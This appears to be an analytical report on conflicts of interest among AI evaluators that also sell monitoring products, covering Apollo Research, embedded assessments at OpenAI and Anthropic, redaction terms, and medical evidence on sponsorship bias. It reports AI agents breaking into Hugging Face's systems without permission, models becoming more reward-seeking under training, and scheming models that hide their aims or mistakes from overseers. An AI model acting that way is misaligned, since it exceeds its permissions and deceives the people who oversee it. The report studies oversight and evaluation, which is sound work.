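| November | | Claims that developers should be able to make about their monitors |
| December | A study of how training favors certain traits | |

That makes six pieces on monitoring and four on scheming. Apollo Research's monitoring page lists no research from before May 2026, so its monitoring work seems to have grown quickly.

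Some of the monitoring papers are directly useful to the product. In one, Apollo tested 16 language models on records of coding agents from three datasets, covering five kinds of failure. The models rated severity from 1 to 10, as Watcher's models do. Apollo's product team could use the results immediately, but Apollo would have had good reason to run the study even without a product, since developers also need reliable monitors.

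The July study of reward-seeking is harder to explain by sales. Apollo examined whether models are becoming better aligned or just better at doing whatever they believe will earn a high score in training. It found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, made reward-seeking stronger. The finding matters a great deal for scheming but has no obvious use for a company that wants its coding agents to stop deleting files. The December paper, which Apollo features on its homepage, also examines which training pressures make misaligned traits more common.

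Apollo Research's change of agenda in May is stronger evidence against a drift toward what customers want. Apollo made the science of scheming in future systems its first priority and evaluations of current models its second. If customers were setting the scheming team's priorities, the reverse order would be more likely, because developers buy evaluations.

In October, Apollo Research announced that it was moving from outside tests of developers' monitors toward embedded evaluations. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the first of these. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and check whether anyone could detect reasoning about such subversion. If Apollo has 37 staff, as one version of its About page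 lists, the pilot will occupy about a sixth of them.

All this suggests that Apollo still takes scheming seriously. But it doesn't test whether risks without a buyer lose attention, because scheming research has a buyer. OpenAI works with Apollo on scheming and offers to pay outside assessors. A better test would be a risk that neither developers nor ordinary businesses want to pay anyone to study, but Apollo's record contains no clear example.

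### Exaggerating the danger

Maschmeyer and colleagues treat threat inflation in commercial cybersecurity reports as well established, citing earlier research that linked it to exaggerated fears of catastrophic cyberattacks. A typical report describes a threat and then promotes products that address it. One researcher at the security firm Kaspersky wrote that the reports were intended as a "PR-coup" to win customers and respect. The reports were still valuable because they gave defenders and scholars technical details that nobody else had published.

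Apollo's website has a similar layout. Hobbhahn (2026), *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, a post by Apollo's chief executive, warns about models that deceive people. It appeared under a banner repeating the words "Try Watcher". The same banner runs above Apollo's other posts, so Apollo may not have chosen it for this one. A reader could still reasonably notice that the company giving the warning also offers a remedy.

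Some of Hobbhahn's evidence came from other organizations, such as Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26% of its internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Apollo didn't produce that number, though Anthropic has its own reasons to advertise Claude's abilities. Hobbhahn also warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. That is an awkward message for a company that sells such a tool, though it might persuade customers to pay for a better one.

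Nobody knows how large the risk of scheming is, so it is hard to say whether Apollo exaggerates it. Apollo's income gives outsiders a reason to check its claims more carefully, but doesn't justify assuming that the risk is smaller than Apollo says. Apollo had also been warning about scheming for more than two years before it had a monitor to sell.

### Outside review of training runs

A seller may push for new rules or industry norms because it would profit from them, because they are a good idea, or both, and it can be hard to tell which. For example, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine how a developer trained its model, in addition to testing the finished version.

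According to this argument, a scheming model can escape detection in its final form if it misbehaves only when its developers can't see it, and they can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. An earlier copy, saved partway through training, might have revealed its aims before the model learned to hide them.

Apollo proposes three kinds of review:

- Evaluators test the saved copies, looking for signs such as an interest in gaining power.
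- They inspect the training data and the tasks for which the developer rewarded the model.
- They review the developer's record of what went wrong in training and how it responded.

The third review addresses a problem that can arise when a developer sees alarming reasoning in a model and adds training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it repeatedly may train the model to write reassuring things while its aims stay the same. Someone who sees only the final model, or even all the training data, might not realize how many times the developer had done this.

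Apollo has a clear commercial interest in these assessments because it intends to carry them out itself. It also argues that outside experts can spread their costs only if many developers take part, and that participation would be the start of a market. It asks policy experts to consider how to put the assessments in place.

But Apollo also makes two points that a company interested only in sales would probably have left out. First, it doubts that outside reviewers would save developers money by finding faulty training tasks early, though that might be its best sales pitch. It doubts this because developers already know their own systems better and have every reason to fix faults that make a model less capable. It thinks outsiders are most useful for problems that developers have less incentive to find. Second, it admits that nobody yet knows how to test properly for scheming during training,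 even with perfect access.

### Embedded evaluators, and who else wants them

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. Afterward, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators would need access like an employee's. Apollo discloses that it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. Its argument also makes tests of finished models, which Apollo had been selling, seem less valuable.

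Apollo's post credits METR and others with earlier versions of this case. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that the leaders of several frontier developers had also called for embedded evaluators that September.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks every frontier developer to accept its conditions. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and academics such as Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, who don't appear to sell a monitor. People with a clearer stake also signed, including a co-founder of the insurer AIUC, the heads of FAR.AI and Transluce, Apollo's mission director Daniel Kokotajlo and two members of Apollo's advisory board. All signed in a personal capacity.

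The letter's signatories, including an Apollo director and two advisers, want embedded evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Under that rule, Apollo could not embed staff at OpenAI and also sell it Watcher on a large scale.

METR makes similar arguments and has no product, which suggests that product income isn't needed to explain Apollo's position. METR still has something to gain, since embedded evaluators get access and influence, and their role gives donors a reason to support them. Support from academics with no stake is better evidence that the basic idea is sound. Sellers' interests are more likely to affect the details, such as how many evaluators a developer must accept, how much it pays them and whether a company with a product qualifies as an evaluator.

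Apollo has already begun to propose such details for monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists six claims about a developer's monitors that an embedded evaluator should check, including that they cover all of the developer's internal uses of AI and would detect an AI that had begun operating outside the developer's control. Apollo would benefit if buyers came to judge all monitors by standards that it helped write. However, the proposal deliberately leaves out systems that block an agent's actions, and blocking is one of Watcher's main features, which is some evidence that Apollo did not design the standard to promote Watcher.

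### Testimony in the Senate

The day after Apollo published its case for embedded evaluators, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee at a hearing called "Rogue AI". Kokotajlo introduced himself in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) as a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads a small research nonprofit. He also holds Apollo's mission seat, so both men had ties to the same seller.

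Both men have relevant expertise. Apollo began testing models for scheming before most lawmakers had heard of it, and Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI partly so that he could speak more freely. Excluding every expert with a financial interest would leave the Senate with few people who have examined unreleased models. It would be better to tell senators about these interests so they can ask whether a proposal would still make sense if the witness had no financial stake in it.

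They could also compare Hobbhahn's testimony with that of a witness who has no product to sell. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) spoke for METR about the Hugging Face attack and similar risks across the industry. Watcher's sales can't easily explain why the two agree on a point, though evaluators from the same small field may share assumptions. Advice that came only from Apollo and would bring it customers would deserve more suspicion.

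Lawmakers may create demand for oversight products without encouragement from sellers. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the hearing's chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested making developers pay for damage their systems cause. A company that might have to pay for an agent's mistakes has a stronger reason to buy a monitor or insurance. News From The States (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Such rules would help Apollo, but also its competitors and evaluators that sell no products.

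### A test that researchers could run

Researchers could measure changes in an organization's priorities by classifying its output before and after it began selling, then comparing it with similar organizations that sell nothing. The steps would be:

1. Collect everything that each organization published in the two years before and after the seller's starting date. That date should be when it first hired staff or raised money for a product, because a launch comes too late.
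2. Agree on a list of risks, and decide which of them customers already pay to reduce, before reading the papers.
3. Remove names and dates, and have two people classify each paper independently.
4. Calculate how much the share of papers on paid-for risks changed at the seller, and subtract the change in the comparison group.

Suppose the share of papers about monitoring rises from 10% to 50% at a seller and from 10% to 35% in the comparison group. The estimated effect of selling is (50 − 10) − (35 − 10) = 15 percentage points. The other 25 points probably reflect changes that affected everyone, such as better coding agents or the Hugging Face attack.

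One seller would not be enough to measure the effect reliably. With 20 papers from the seller and 60 from the comparison group in each period, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 29 points, so an effect of 15 points could easily be chance. Eight such sellers and a comparison group four times as large would reduce the margin to about 12 points. Both true margins would be wider, because papers from one organization tend to follow the same plan.

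METR, Redwood Research and UK AISI could form part of the comparison group, though they differ from Apollo in size and purpose. They might also change what they study if sellers make monitoring more prominent. The test would then underestimate the influence of sales, for the same reason that studies of direct sponsorship can miss changes across a field.

Counting papers also gives a short post the same weight as a year's research. Organizations could fix this by disclosing how many months their researchers spent on each risk, along with the total number of researchers. Readers could then tell whether work on a neglected risk had shrunk or had only become a smaller share of the research because the organization grew.

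Testing whether organizations that sell monitors exaggerate AI risks would require a separate experiment. Researchers could ask staff at organizations that do and don't sell monitors to review the same records of AI incidents and rate how dangerous each incident was. If the sellers' staff gave higher ratings, they might be exaggerating, or experience with customers might have taught them to notice more. Including incidents whose consequences are known to the researchers but not to the participants would help distinguish these explanations.

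## Who decides what a paid or embedded evaluator may publish?

An evaluator can usually choose its own research topics, but it often has to share the decision about what to publish. It needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer normally attaches conditions to the report. These conditions hardly matter for public models. For example, METR evaluated several publicly downloadable DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, so it didn't need anyone's approval to publish its findings.

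### The contract terms OpenAI published in 2025

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with organizations that test its models before release. It called the excerpts illustrative, and their wording suggests they come from more than one agreement, so a particular evaluator's terms may differ.

One clause lets an evaluator reuse its work for research, teaching and academic publication if it first submits the text to OpenAI and gets written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit refusals to those two grounds, so an evaluator with a harsh but accurate report has to rely on OpenAI's stated practice. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI follows it. METR and Irregular both published reports on GPT-5 after such a review, and Apollo published one on an earlier model, o1. Nobody has a list of the reports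 OpenAI refused, and an evaluator might breach its contract by supplying one, because the terms of the agreement are confidential.

The excerpts also make OpenAI's unreleased models confidential, along with their outputs and anything the evaluator creates by using them. Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on the date of the proposed publication, so an evaluator can say more after a launch. But the definition includes "versions and snapshots", so a saved copy that OpenAI never released stays confidential even after the finished model launches.

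Evaluators often test an early copy, so this detail can change what readers learn. Suppose Harrow, the invented company that studies hidden mistakes, finds that an early copy of a model hides its mistakes in 8% of tasks. OpenAI trains the model further and releases it, and Harrow repeats the test on the public version and gets 2%. Harrow can ask to publish the 2% as an ordinary result, but it needs special permission to disclose the 8%. Without the 8%, readers would not know that the rate had dropped, either because further training made the model hide fewer mistakes or because it taught the model to hide them better.

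Another excerpt is more permissive, letting researchers publish results from the released version of a model without approval if the publication is noncommercial. It also lifts restrictions on most other information after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time in AI, so this mostly helps people studying the failures of models that few still use.

### What "noncommercial" means for a seller

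METR has no product, so it loses nothing under a ban on commercial use. The same ban limits what a company like Apollo or Irregular can do with its own discoveries. If its testers find a new form of deception in an unreleased model, they may be able to write a paper about it, but the company cannot add the examples to the data it uses for its monitor. A separate clause prohibits using confidential information "commercially or otherwise" except to do the work OpenAI ordered. Other cases are harder to classify, such as a research post on a website that also advertises the evaluator's product.

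Publication could loosen the restriction, because once OpenAI has approved a paper and it is public, the evaluator could probably use the facts in it as freely as its competitors can. The evaluator might still be unable to use the underlying data or test software, since the excerpts allow for contracts in which OpenAI owns the work and licenses it back. An evaluator that sells products therefore has an additional reason to publish, which benefits others too, but also an additional reason to write something that OpenAI will approve.

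One excerpt makes an exception for things the evaluator develops independently, but only if the people who develop them had no access to OpenAI's information. To rely on this exception, a seller has to keep its product engineers away from the client's material. That would be difficult for Apollo, because the team that builds Watcher also tests developers' monitors. If Apollo's contract contains the clause, it might struggle to show that an improvement to Watcher didn't draw on what its staff saw at OpenAI. Gray Swan's investor describes the company's product and its work for developers as the same work. That would be hard to reconcile with these terms, so Gray Swan has presumably negotiated different ones.

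The noncommercial limit reduces one conflict of interest, because an evaluator that cannot sell what it learns from a test has less reason to design the test around its product. But it also weakens one of the better arguments for combining research with sales, that customers should be better protected as the seller learns how the newest models fail.

### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded assessors see far more than earlier evaluators did, so more of what they know is confidential. Anthropic's recent dealings with METR illustrate this trade-off between access and freedom to publish.

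On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and to give the public reasoned conclusions about information it could not release. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't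 reveal what Anthropic removed.

Five days later, METR published a review begun under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's feedback. But METR based this fairly light review entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it had seen little that Anthropic would need to protect.

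METR's next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, had a very different result. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, it had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories announced in October.

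Anthropic made no cuts when it could have blocked the report outright, but it made many after METR had seen much more. A developer's formal powers are a poor guide to how much readers will learn, because the amount it wants to remove depends on how much it has shown the evaluator.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer trying to suppress awkward findings would have had reason to remove that one.

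### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI set common protocols for disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Access varies by assessor.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December examining the tests OpenAI uses to check whether models are aligned. The staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal OpenAI model, and read the models' unedited chains of thought. They can request more access during the pilot and will report what they requested and what OpenAI refused.

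| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with all four assessors | Individual terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equipment and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to an agreed scope | Apollo: selected models, training data and monitoring records. Goodfire: model internals. METR: the largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: a handful of models and selected alignment tests |
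| Pay | METR accepts none | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment that does not depend on results | METR and Transluce accept none; Apollo's general policy is to charge a market price |
| Redaction | Announced as narrow, preset categories; broader in METR's November assessment | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Apollo: not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Delay | Anthropic cannot block publication | OpenAI can request a delay | Apollo will publish two reports; Goodfire will publish as its work progresses |
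| Unreleased models | METR may publish conclusions, subject to redaction | Confidential under the 2025 contract excerpts | Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Appeals | METR can criticize a redaction publicly | A process for resolving disputes | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should not own Anthropic shares or depend on the company | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods | OpenAI screens Transluce's embedded staff for conflicts |

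Delaying publication comes from a custom in computer security called responsible disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and waits for a repair before telling the public, so that criminals don't learn of it first. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors also included time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, but it makes less sense for a finding that a model often deceives its users, since publishing that finding gives criminals little help. Developers release models every few months, so even a short delay could postpone a warning about a model until after its release.

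Transluce's right of appeal is unusually specific. If it cannot settle a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI, it can go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete report, including the parts OpenAI removes from the public version. Transluce can therefore tell somebody with authority about a serious problem in an unreleased model, but the public depends on the committee to act on it.

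A cooling-off rule, which delays job moves between an assessor and the company it assessed, can apply to every evaluator, because anyone embedded at OpenAI might hope to work there. Conflict-of-interest disclosures matter more for Apollo and Goodfire, whose owners could profit from a good relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly offered to buy Goodfire, but the sale seems to have fallen through. Mowshowitz summarizes the report as saying that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more useful on its own.

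### Which terms depend on having a product?

Payment is the clearest difference, but it doesn't fully separate sellers from other evaluators. Transluce sells Docent, but like METR it is working unpaid, receiving only computing, equipment and desks from OpenAI. So a seller can refuse payment for the assessments where independence matters most and earn its income elsewhere.

Goodfire's arrangement has a different purpose, which is to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Goodfire's researchers will use its own platform for this, and OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of their findings, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, possibly by more than an outside report would, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing. If Goodfire later judged whether that training had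 gone well, it would be reviewing its own work.

Redaction and OpenAI's limits on access affect evaluators whether or not they sell oversight products. METR provides the best comparison because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It has employee-like access at Anthropic, while at OpenAI it can choose its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one large training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. METR's business model is the same in both places, so the difference in access must come mainly from the developers.

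### Reporting the limits of one's own work

Apollo Research calls the right to tell the public about an evaluation's conditions and limits "meta-transparency", and considers OpenAI's agreement on this an essential part of its pilot. If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

The right also covers conversations. For example, an OpenAI employee might tell an Apollo researcher that a monitor had been switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it (the agreement calls this an attestation) or Apollo established it from other evidence. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. The rule protects both organizations from the publication of careless rumors, but it also gives OpenAI some control over facts that its own employees know to be true.

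METR and Transluce have similar rights. METR's November assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a big change from METR's early trials of GPT-4 and Claude, and from its 2026 joint report, which a company could silently withdraw from. It also differs from the 2025 contract excerpts, under which an evaluator might not even be allowed to mention that it needed approval.

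Readers can infer something from a redaction even when they cannot see what the developer removed. Suppose a developer redacts 60% of the unfavorable evidence in a report and 30% of the favorable evidence, and a fifth of all the evidence is unfavorable. Of every 100 pieces of evidence, the developer removes 36, of which 12 are unfavorable. A reader who learns only that the developer removed a piece should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it was unfavorable from 20% to 33%. A developer that knows readers will reason this way has a motive to redact less.

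But the reader still has to guess how selective the developer was. METR wrote that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard even to describe without revealing information METR had agreed to protect. It also found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both METR and Anthropic quite uncertain. In such a case, even if the evaluator honestly discloses that important evidence is missing, readers have little to help them decide whether to trust its judgment.

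Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable. This rule is useful but hard to enforce, because almost everything an embedded assessor sees is confidential, and OpenAI could honestly cite confidentiality as its reason for a redaction.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on September 12. The promise followed the Hugging Face attack and a similar commitment from Anthropic. Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's November program fell far short of that promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

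Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. An assessor that sees only the documents it knows to request could miss a problem that employees are discussing. Von Arx thinks interviews are important because employees can tell an assessor what it has overlooked.

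OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It noted that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling its pledge under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but points out that Altman's promise went further and that OpenAI's announcement did not mention that promise.

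The assessors don't claim to have what Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research had warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence over decisions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo had said the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result.

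Commercial interest isn't necessary to explain why Apollo accepted weak terms. Apollo may need OpenAI as a client and as a name on Watcher's sales site, but METR and Transluce also accepted limited access, and they took no payment. All four may have judged that some access was better than none, and that a successful pilot would make it easier to ask for more. Transluce already plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. Apollo's public complaint is also some evidence against the worry that a company with a product will keep quiet to please a developer. It complained near the start of a four-month project, when OpenAI could still make the rest of the work difficult.

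The risk of accepting such terms is that a developer gets credit for inviting independent assessors regardless of how much they can see. Allowing the assessors to describe the limits on their access reduces this risk, but only for people who read beyond the announcement.

### Three reasons for withholding a result

An evaluator may withhold a result because publishing it would be dangerous. If Harrow discovers a prompt that makes a public model give detailed help with a biological weapon, it should tell the developer and keep the prompt secret. Usually only the method is dangerous to publish, so Harrow could still announce that the safeguard had failed. The reason for secrecy also weakens with time if the developer can repair the flaw.

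Another reason to limit what an evaluator publishes is to protect the client's secrets. The client may have shared its training methods or computing plans only because the evaluator promised not to reveal them. Without such promises, evaluators would see less. But the secrecy mainly benefits the client, so FAR.AI has refused contracts that would restrict its right to publish what it learns.

Safety and commercial reasons for redaction can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. Someone worried about a race to build more powerful systems might welcome that on safety grounds, but the same redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors. Both motives may be sincere, and METR's readers cannot tell how much each one mattered.

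The third possible reason is the evaluator's own commercial interest. Harrow might test its monitor against a new model, find that it misses most of the model's hidden mistakes, and decide not to publish until the next version does better. It might also keep its best examples of hidden mistakes private so that a competitor can't copy its product. Unlike the other two reasons, this one protects only the evaluator. Withholding results for this reason also requires no contract or redaction, so the right to report a developer's restrictions would not expose it.

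As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an AI evaluator suppressing a result to protect its own product. Some cybersecurity firms openly do something milder by keeping their most detailed reports for paying customers. In the nearest AI example, METR was concerned about its relationships with developers, rather than a product, when it wrote its joint report.

The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because few AI evaluators have sold products for long, and outsiders would not learn of an unpublished result unless an employee disclosed it. Apollo's policy of turning down work that would misrepresent its findings applies to pressure from clients, and would not settle what Apollo should do with a result that reflects badly on Watcher.

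### How sponsorship affects published results in medicine

Researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship on published results most thoroughly in medicine, where companies often pay for studies of their own products. Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues wrote *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an organization that compiles medical evidence. They reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors.

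Lundh and colleagues reported that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as studies with other sponsors to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors were favorable on each measure, about 64 out of 100 industry studies would have favorable results and about 67 would have favorable conclusions. The researchers could not tell whether sponsorship affected reports of harm, because only four papers provided usable data and the estimate was very imprecise.

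The industry studies were about as good as the others at randomly assigning patients to treatments and keeping track of them afterward, and somewhat better at preventing patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A reviewer using a standard quality checklist would therefore not have caught the difference. Some of it may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for large studies only when a product looks promising. But sponsors can also compare their product with a weak alternative or leave disappointing studies unpublished.

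The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies. This finding comes from only six papers, but it is harder to explain by companies choosing promising products, because a better drug should improve both the results and the conclusions. It suggests that some of the bias enters when people write up their results.

An AI company that publishes a test of its own monitor is in much the same position as a drug company that sponsors a trial. A developer that pays an evaluator to test its model is in a similar position, although the evaluator has its own reputation to protect. Nobody has measured how these conflicts of interest affect results in AI, and the medical figures don't show how large the effect would be.

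Lundh and colleagues could compare conclusions with results only because the studies reported both. The conclusions of METR's assessment of Anthropic are public, but most of the best evidence isn't. METR took no payment from Anthropic, so there is less reason to suspect this kind of bias. If a paid evaluator published under the same terms, readers could not check whether its conclusions were more favorable than its evidence justified.

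## Do outsiders trust findings from an organization that sells the remedy?

Readers who cannot see an evaluator's evidence have to judge the work by other clues, and one of the easiest to check is who paid for it. The best evidence on how people use that clue comes from laboratory experiments on advice and from medicine, where doctors often read trials sponsored by the company that sells the drug.

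### Doctors judging sponsored trials

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues made up three drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, and wrote summaries of fictional trials of them. They gave three summaries to each of 269 internists, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*. The trials had high, medium or low rigor. Each summary named one of the 12 largest drug companies as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or mentioned no funder. The researchers assigned the versions at random, which let them separate the effect of the funder from that of the trial's quality.

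The doctors could tell a rigorous trial from a weak one. But among equally rigorous trials, they found the company-funded ones less credible and were less willing to act on them. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law center at Harvard, notes that this was true even of large, well-designed trials. The result concerned Kesselheim's team, who thought a trial's rigor should matter more than its funding.

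*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of NEJM, which published the study, sided with the doctors. Readers can't tell from a summary whether a company withheld data, left unfavorable trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. If companies do these things more often than public funders, doctors are right to trust their trials less, though The Incidental Economist points out that nobody knows how much less they should trust them.

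The doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosure, so some may have given the skeptical answers they thought the researchers wanted. Other randomized studies found less skepticism. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation*, Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. Disclosing that a company had funded the trial did not change how reliable or relevant they found it. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions.

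The psychiatrists' judgments didn't match the attitudes they expressed toward the drug industry. Similarly, if a survey asked officials whether they would trust an AI evaluator paid by a developer, their answers might not match how they would judge its findings. Psychiatrists who received visits from drug company representatives, or money from a company, also found the trial more credible. Many close readers of AI evaluations work with developers, and they may be similarly inclined to believe the evaluations.

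### Can disclosing a conflict make advice worse?

An organization with a conflict of interest can disclose it and let readers decide how much to believe. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can leave readers worse off.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. Each of the 147 Carnegie Mellon University undergraduates who took part played an adviser or an estimator. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses, but they saw each jar for only about ten seconds, from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30, and they sent the estimators suggested values.

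In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told estimators about this incentive in only one of those two, in large bold type just below the adviser's suggestion. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
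|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

When advisers knew that the estimator had been warned, they raised their suggestions by another $4. Warned estimators became more skeptical, but the gap between the suggestion and their guess grew by less than $2.50. The warned estimators made larger errors and earned less, while their advisers earned more. The difference in errors was statistically significant, but the differences in earnings narrowly missed significance.

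Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behavior. Some may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice, and some may feel less guilty about exaggerating because the other person has had fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that examined both explanations.

Estimators may discount too little because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore suggested figures that were 50% too high or too low to 112 students, then asked them questions such as the population of the United States, which was 281 million at the time. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers. Warning students that the number came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low made no significant difference.

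The coin experiment had a flaw. People tended to underestimate what the jars were worth, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. This probably explains why undisclosed bias didn't increase their errors. In a second experiment, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those who gained from high estimates suggested $236,000, or $255,000 if they had to write out a disclosure by hand. This time disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly, which tended to help them, but advisers who disclosed also gave advice that was further from the true prices.

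The harm may be smaller outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm in some experiments, but they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying.

AI evaluators have more reason to be careful than anonymous students do, because they sign their reports and usually explain their methods, so other researchers may catch an exaggeration. But when an evaluator can publish only its conclusions and a list of its conflicts, its readers are in much the same position as someone guessing what a coin jar holds.

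### Two opposite mistakes

A reader can reject sound work because of who paid for it, or trust biased work because the organization was open about the payment.

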